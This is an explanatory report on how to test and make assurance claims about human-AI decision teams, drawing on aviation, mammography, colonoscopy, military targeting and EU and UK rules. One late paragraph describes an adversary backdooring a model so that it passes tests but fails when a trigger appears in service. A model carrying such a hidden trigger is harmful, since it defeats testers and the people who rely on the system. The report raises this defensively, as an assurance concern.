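Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS moved the nose down by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it, if necessary by switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it.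 In the real flights, the same bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the airline pilots had several problems to diagnose at once.

Boeing had evidence that a pilot might respond too slowly. A US House of Representatives committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the company, following federal guidance, assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Years before the 737 MAX crashes, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A single slow response doesn't show how most pilots would perform, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

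Lack of training clearly contributed to the first crash. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a short computer course. But knowledge of MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe landing. The day before the first crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. By the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how to respond. The pilots switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying very fast and they couldn't correct the stabiliser by hand.

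The Safety Board made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The Board asked the agency to make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that relied on immediate and correct action by pilots, accounting for all the alerts a failure might set off. It also called for better ways to check such assumptions during certification, developed with human factors experts, and for cockpit tools that help pilots work out which problem to handle first. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required both new software and simulator training, so no one can tell from the aircraft's later record how much each contributed.

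### Mammography software in the clinic

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved the first system in 1998. Researchers followed the software from early studies into ordinary clinics, where they could measure results over hundreds of thousands of readings.

Early results for computer-aided detection in mammography were promising. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues collected 115 cancers that were visible enough to act on but that radiologists had missed. The software marked 77% of them. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey reported that radiologists at one US clinic found 41 cancers in 12,860 mammograms before looking at the software's marks and a total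 of 49 after.

The first study measured the software's marks, so applying its results to a clinic means assuming that radiologists will act on correct marks and dismiss false ones. That is hard to do all day, because only about five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer and nearly all the marks are therefore false. The second study measured radiologists, but they had to commit to an unaided reading before seeing the marks. A busy radiologist outside the study could look at the marks sooner, or search less carefully because the software would search too.

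Two large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine practice found much less benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared results before and after clinics adopted CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 130,000 that they read without it.

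| | Cancers found: without CAD | Cancers found: with CAD | Healthy women correctly cleared: without CAD | Healthy women correctly cleared: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In the first study, the increase in cancers found could be due to chance, but the fall in healthy women correctly cleared was statistically significant, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Only seven clinics in that study had adopted CAD. The second study was much larger and found no benefit on either measure.

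Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. The radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. Because the same radiologists read both ways, differences in skill between users and non-users can't explain the gap, although the patients and clinics may have differed. Radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked, as the Sandia participants did with towers. Neither study tested whether more training with CAD would have changed this.

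Modern AI did better in a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the comparison group, the usual two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

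The trial ran inside a working screening programme, so its readers were typical users of the system there, and they were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with newer staff can't assume the same result, since inexperienced radiologists were by far the easiest to mislead with wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. The improvement over CAD could come from the newer software's greater accuracy or from the change in who read which mammograms, so it doesn't prove that radiologists have become better at using advice. A US clinic where a single radiologist reads each mammogram would adopt the software without the workflow that the Swedish trial tested.

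### Unaided skill after AI arrives

Even a good trial in the right clinic measures operators at a particular time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happened to doctors' unaided skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

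The researchers compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the drop reflects lost skill, it suggests that long experience doesn't prevent that loss.

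The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Tired or hurried doctors are another possible explanation, because the centres did 795 of these examinations in the three months before introducing the AI and 1,382 in the three months after, including those with AI.

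The AI-assisted examinations give a further reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If loss of skill were the only change, the AI should have made up for at least some of it, and it may have done so. But a change in patients or workload would also lower both of the later rates. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to start using the AI later than others and compare everyone's unaided results over a year or more.

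The possible loss of skill still matters to testers because a test of the AI would not reveal it. The loss would appear only when doctors worked without the system after using it for some time. Refresher practice might preserve the skill, as it might for the Patriot officers who rarely practised tracking aircraft, but the colonoscopy study did not test this.

### Maven's new users

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and choose targets, now has users far beyond the unit whose results made it famous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) trace its spread in *Beyond Targeting*. The 18th Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations,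 had licences. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the Pentagon is extending the system to logistics, supply chains and budgets.

Anyone who expects the corps's results elsewhere is assuming that new users are as practised as the soldiers who helped to develop Maven. The published totals of users and licences are little guide to how practised new users are. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting AI decision tools into command centres during real operations, partly to build a community of experienced users. That may be the fastest way to produce experts, but some people will learn where the software goes wrong while making real decisions.

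Those decisions may also leave less time for checking. The Pentagon's AI chief said at a conference covered by Defense One that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now receive them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Faster delivery could give staff more time to examine an image, unless commanders use all the time saved to act sooner. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval would be enough to ensure control. Their concern is plausible, but measuring how many wrong recommendations staff catch at different speeds would provide much stronger evidence.

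Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, has looked for evidence in the outcomes of strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis published jointly with The Intercept, examines Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date:

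| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for nearly two thirds of the increase in deaths. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, judging by these rounded figures.

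The published analysis acknowledges that factors other than Maven contributed. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules on protecting civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Amnesty International (2019) dates the sharp increase in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven.

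The Airwars analysis supports its conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but it can't show that Maven increased harm, because the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Without a record of those strikes and who operated the software, outsiders can't test whether training made a difference. The software has also changed since Maven's first models, which had detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny. Results from that period are therefore poor evidence about today's system.

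A correct detection can still lead to a bad decision. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the people in the vehicle as three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. A standalone test would have counted the detection as a success because the vehicle was there. The commander had to judge separately, in the middle of a raid, whether its occupants were a threat.

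The strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, has also become part of the debate about AI targeting. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, and satellite evidence that the building was once inside a neighbouring military compound. Someone may therefore have relied on old information. But these facts don't establish what the people who approved the strike checked, or whether AI helped choose the target, so they are not evidence about how operators use AI advice.

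### Telling the causes apart

An agency whose results get worse after a test needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The formula for team accuracy shows how similar the symptoms can look. The well-trained operator in the earlier invented example was right 90.3% of the time. Each row below changes one thing about that team, again with invented figures:

| Cause | What changes | Team accuracy |
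|---|---|---|
| Different people | The over-trusting operator takes over | 83.3% |
| Less training | The operator accepts 90% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice, instead of 97% and 40% | 84.2% |
| Time pressure | The operator accepts 60% of wrong advice and is right half the time after rejecting advice | 86.7% |
| Skill loss | The operator is right half the time after rejecting advice | 88.2% |
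| Growing trust | The operator accepts 99% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice | 87.8% |
| A software update that works badly in local conditions | The algorithm is right 75% of the time, instead of 85% | 84.6% |

Skill loss and growing trust each lower the team's accuracy by two to three points, so accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish them. Seeded errors would help detect growing trust, because an operator who trusts the software more accepts more of them. A set of photographs without boxes would reveal a loss of skill. If newcomers do worse than people who took part in the original test, the cause is probably a change of staff or a shorter course. Comparing busy and quiet shifts would give some idea of the effect of time pressure.

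Running the old and new software on the same photographs would show whether an update had made the algorithm worse, but not whether operators had become less watchful with a better version, as people did at Sandia.

Skill loss is probably the easiest cause to overlook, because the software makes up for most of it. In the table it accounts for only two points. But if inspectors' accuracy without the software had fallen from 70% to 50%, the full 20-point drop would show on the first day the system was unavailable.

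## What can be claimed about a tested human-machine team

Results can change so much after a test that an assurance claim needs to include the conditions under which they should hold. Two common claims about decision-support systems, "the system is 90% accurate" and "a human reviews every output", leave out nearly all of those conditions.

The first could describe the software alone or people using it, and those people could be experts or beginners. It also doesn't state how common targets were in the test. If one photograph in ten contains a cooling tower, software that never reports one is right about 90% of the photographs but finds no towers. Even when a score for the software alone is sound, technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance", according to Wallin (2025) of the Center for a New American Security.

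The second claim describes a procedure but not its result. The over-trusting operator in the earlier example could review every output and still accept 90% of the wrong ones. Reviewing outputs can also miss objects that the software failed to detect, such as a tower it didn't box, because there is no output to review.

### Rewriting the two claims

Suppose the safeguards agency tests version 4.2 of the cooling tower software, which is right 85% of the time, with 60 inspectors. It picks them at random from everyone who has passed its two-day course in the past year. Each inspector judges a different set of 100 daytime photographs, one in ten of which contains a tower, and has up to a minute for each. On average, the inspectors are right 90.3% of the time and correct 42% of the software's mistakes. The agency can now replace both claims:

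| Incomplete claim | Conditional claim |
|---|---|
| The system is 90% accurate | Inspectors who passed the two-day course in the past year, using version 4.2, correctly judge on average at least 88% of daytime photographs, when one in ten contains a tower and they have up to a minute for each (95% confidence) |
| A human reviews every output | Inspectors who passed the two-day course in the past year, using version 4.2, correct on average at least 37% of its mistakes on daytime photographs, including towers it failed to box, when one in ten contains a tower and they have up to a minute for each (95% confidence) |

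The percentages are lower than the test averages because a different random group of 60 might have scored worse. They are based on assumed standard deviations of 8 points for inspectors' true accuracy and 15 points for their success in correcting mistakes. "95% confidence" means that the method sets the lower limit too high in only 5% of tests, not that 95% of inspectors reach 88%.

The second rewritten claim is far less reassuring than the original. In the test, inspectors missed 58% of the software's mistakes. A manager told this might add a second inspector, but would see no reason to if told only that a human reviews every output.

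Nobody can list every condition of a test, and a claim with forty conditions would be useless. A claim should include the conditions that would probably change the result if they were different. For example, it should state the time limit, because inspectors check less when hurried, but it can omit the colour of the office walls.

### An assurance case for the detection software

An assurance case explains why a claim should be believed. It breaks the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check, gives evidence for each, and argues from them to the main claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) recommends the same structure on a smaller scale, saying that developers should provide evidence for their arguments that they have tested an AI system enough.

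For the fictional detection software, the main claim is that inspectors in service correctly judge at least 88% of photographs on average, under the conditions above. A short case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Where it comes from | If inspectors in service have less training than those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 is right on at least 84% of photographs like the agency's | 85% right on 5,000 photographs | Standalone test | Still true |
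| Qualified inspectors using it are right at least 88% of the time on average | 60 inspectors, 6,000 decisions | Team test | Still true of qualified inspectors |
| Qualified inspectors correct at least 37% of its mistakes | 900 decisions about wrong advice | Team test | Still true of qualified inspectors |
| The inspectors now using it have the same qualification as those tested | Course content, dates and examination results | Training records | **False** |
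| The software, photographs and time limits are the same as in the test, and accuracy has not fallen | Version records, and monthly checks on photographs with known answers | Monitoring | The checks may reveal lower accuracy, but only after some bad decisions |

The argument relies on the tests to show what qualified inspectors can do, and on training records and monitoring to show that the test conditions still apply. If the agency shortens the course, the claim about qualifications fails. The team test is then no longer evidence about the people doing the job, although it is still accurate for those who took it. In the earlier example, less training cut the team's accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, which would make the main claim false even though the software had not changed.

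People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so someone else should look for gaps. One gap here is that the inspectors knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than usual. The agency could address this in the monthly checks by mixing the test photographs into ordinary work without telling inspectors which they are.

### The average operator and nearly all operators

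An average of 90% could mean that every inspector is right about 90% of the time, or that four in five are right 95% of the time and the rest only 70%. The difference doesn't matter much if the agency spreads its photographs over all its inspectors and wants to know the total number of mistakes. But if a single inspector covers a whole country, the agency needs a claim that holds for nearly every inspector.

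Suppose the agency sets a standard of 85% accuracy and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of qualified inspectors meet it. If exactly 90% did, the chance that 29 randomly chosen inspectors would all pass is:

0.9<sup>29</sup> = 0.047

If fewer than 90% met the standard, the chance would be even smaller. So if all 29 pass, the agency can make its claim, because that result would be less than 5% likely if the claim were false. Testing 28 is not quite enough, since 0.9<sup>28</sup> is 0.052.

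The agency can't make the claim if there is even one failure among the 29 inspectors. It could plan a larger test that allows one failure among 46 inspectors, or two among 61, but it has to choose the size beforehand. If it kept adding inspectors after each failure until the results supported the claim, it would make false claims more than 5% of the time.

The test is hard to pass even with a good workforce. If 95% of inspectors meet the standard, all 29 will pass only about 23% of the time, and if 99% do, about 75% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that many inspectors are below standard. A smaller workforce requires fewer people to be tested, because each person is a larger share of the total. An agency with only 40 qualified inspectors could make the same claim after 18 out of 18 passed.

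The calculation assumes that the tester judges each pass or fail without error, which is rarely true because an inspector's score on 100 photographs depends partly on luck. An inspector whose true accuracy is 84%, just below the standard, has about a 46% chance of scoring at least 85. If every substandard inspector had that accuracy, 29 passes out of 29 would support a claim about only 82% of inspectors, rather than 90%. Raising the pass mark to 90 would cut that inspector's chance of passing to about 6%, but an inspector whose true accuracy is 90% would then fail about four times in ten. The agency would probably do better to use more photographs per person.

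### Qualification and recertification

An agency can apply a test result to new inspectors only if they have the same qualification as those tested, so the qualification has to measure something relevant, which a certificate of attendance doesn't. The doctors in the second Lahore trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and their scores still fell when the advice contained deliberate errors. A better qualification would include an examination with both right and wrong advice, because an inspector who rejected everything would do very well if all the advice were wrong.

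The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University similarly proposes that military operators receive thorough training on a system's capabilities and limits. Those involved in lethal operations would also take examinations for an official qualification suited to their role. Commanders would decide when, where and in what context their staff may use the system, so the conditions attached to a claim about the team would become orders.

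CSET also wants the armed forces to certify whole units regularly, and it wants units to share performance data with analysts and testers. Each unit would have a Responsible AI Officer, who would record flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, as safety officers already do for accidents.

Regular certification of units matters because staff leave. Suppose a fifth of a unit's qualified inspectors leave and are replaced by people with less training. Using the earlier figures, the unit's average accuracy falls from 90.3% to 89.1%, still above the claimed 88%. But the replacements average 84.2%, below the 85% standard, so the claim that at least 90% of inspectors meet that standard is probably false. A unit that monitored only its average accuracy could take years to notice the problem.

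*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, recommends that people who oversee high-risk systems have a documented assessment of their competence. Employers would review the assessment at least once a year or when the system changes. But the paper advises against certifying AI literacy until researchers have developed and validated ways to measure it, because certification could become a box-ticking exercise that encourages untested courses. It cites a 2024 review which found that the validated AI literacy tests were designed for students and the general public.

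The two proposals are compatible because they concern different kinds of training. General AI literacy is hard to measure, but skill with one system is much easier to measure. The agency can give inspectors an exam and then check whether those who pass make better decisions in the team test. If they don't, the agency should change the exam before using it to decide who may work with the software.

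### What logs can and can't show

A useful log would record the software version, the inspector's qualification, any answer the inspector gave before seeing the advice, the advice itself, the final decision and the time taken. The agency could then see whether inspectors were accepting more of the software's advice, or deciding faster, than they did in the test.

But the overall acceptance rate can hide a large fall in accuracy. In the earlier example, the less-trained operator accepts less right advice than the well-trained one but more wrong advice, and the two differences nearly cancel out:

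| Operator | Share of all advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Less-trained | 87.8% | 84.2% |

The two would look almost the same in the log. To tell them apart, the agency has to know which advice was wrong, either because it inserted the errors or because it later learned the truth. Safeguards inspectors may visit a site and find out, but a commander may never learn what was inside a building. Where the agency rarely learns the truth, seeding errors during training or quiet shifts is probably the only practical way to keep the evidence up to date.

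*AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also calls for logs and readable records of the AI's reasoning. It recommends extending the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, which the directive doesn't cover. Under the proposal, a named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how these systems fail, but the memo doesn't propose an examination or recertification.

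Requiring operators to review every target has the same weakness as claiming that a human reviews every output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves warn that operators under time pressure struggle to verify the recommendations independently. A commander who adopted the rule would still need to test the team at realistic speed to learn how many wrong targets the reviewers catch. The proposed training would make people aware of failures, but the experiments on process control and AI literacy suggest that practice with a system's actual mistakes works better than being told about them.

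The memo also raises a problem that operator training would not solve. An adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears in service. The agency's claim would then be false from the start, although every test result was genuine. An assurance case for a military system therefore also needs evidence about who had access to the model and its training data.

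### When to test again

After a software update, the agency can rerun the standalone test within hours. It should also run a short team test, because inspectors may become less watchful as the software improves. If the training course changes, the standalone result is still valid, but the agency has to repeat the team test with people who took the new course. If the agency starts recruiting people with no background in nuclear engineering, it needs a team test with those recruits, even if the software and the course stay the same.

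The UK directive requires testers to check an updated AI system's existing functions as well as any new ones, and it requires projects to involve users in testing updates. If testers demonstrated a system's performance in a different environment from the one where people will use it, they must analyse the differences. Staff must also monitor its performance in service. These rules would catch a faulty update, but a shorter training course for operators doesn't change the AI, so an organisation might easily overlook it unless the approved conditions of use specify the operators' training.

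### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act and the UK directive both require organisations to train people who oversee AI. Neither the Act's articles on literacy and oversight nor the directive's training provisions require evidence that the training improves those people's decisions.

The AI Act covers most of the medical systems discussed earlier, but not systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation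 and burdened small businesses in particular.

Even the original version required little evidence. Under the European Commission's 2025 *AI Literacy* guidance, employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew or obtain a certificate, and an internal record of training was enough. Such a record shows that people attended a course, but not what they learned.

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, suppliers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article mentions training only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces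 in a crowd, where two trained and competent people must normally confirm each match separately.

Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A supplier might satisfy Article 14's awareness requirement by putting a warning on the screen, but a short text about ChatGPT's limits failed to stop students from adopting its wrong recommendations. Article 14 doesn't require suppliers to measure how many seeded errors overseers catch, which would be much better evidence that the overseers can oversee the system.

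According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Commission's guidance adds that relying on the instructions for use isn't enough. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring qualified operators, but Article 26 doesn't define the necessary competence or require employers to test for it. The automatic logs also may not record whether the operator accepted the system's advice.

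The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing operators doesn't change a system's design, so a private hospital could replace every trained operator of an older system without bringing it under these rules.

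### What UK defence policy requires

The UK directive focuses more on what operators should learn. It calls training critical for helping users understand a system's behaviour and limits and adjust their trust to different conditions. The training should cover a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones that stress the human-machine team and force it back to older ways of working. This resembles the practice with failures that helped operators in the process-control experiments.

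The directive requires leaders to provide training and supervision until staff are competent enough (a "must"), but only recommends an analysis of the competence that each role requires (a "should"). In 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles. A commander therefore has no common standard for deciding when staff are competent.

The strictest requirement is that when the people and the AI in a team learn from each other's behaviour, someone must assure that team's overall behaviour case by case. That would presumably require a team test, but most decision-support systems don't learn from their operators in this way. The Pentagon's manual for AI testers goes further in this respect by requiring every programme to plan an evaluation of its human-machine team.

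More recent British policy emphasises using AI more than proving competence. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the defence secretary and other defence leaders, encourages all staff to use AI and take existing training within a year. It also promises that every major exercise will include AI and record the lessons. Those exercises could provide good evidence about training at little extra cost if organisers seeded errors and compared units that had taken different courses.

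### Limiting access to qualified operators

The main objection to conditional claims is that people forget the conditions. A test report may describe the inspectors, the course and the photographs, but the next briefing shortens this to "90% accurate". Maven's spread from one practised corps to 20,000 users shows how quickly the people using a system can change. On this view, testers should assume that anyone might use the software and report how well it works with poorly trained people.

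That is sensible for software that anyone can download. But an organisation that controls its software can build some of the conditions into it, so that nobody has to remember them. The cooling tower software could check an inspector's qualification at login and deny access if it had expired. It could also block versions that the agency hadn't tested, or warn inspectors about photographs taken at night.

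A login lock can confirm that someone passed an examination, but not that they are awake, have a full minute for each photograph, or are using their own account. The agency would still need to monitor those conditions. The lock is also of little use if the qualification is poor.

Barring less-trained inspectors from using the software can also do harm if no qualified inspector is on duty. In an earlier example, inspectors with one day of training were right 70% of the time alone and 85.1% of the time with the software, so refusing them access would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The agency should probably let a less-trained inspector use the software under supervision, or with a second inspector checking the decisions, and record the results separately because they wouldn't count toward a claim about qualified inspectors.
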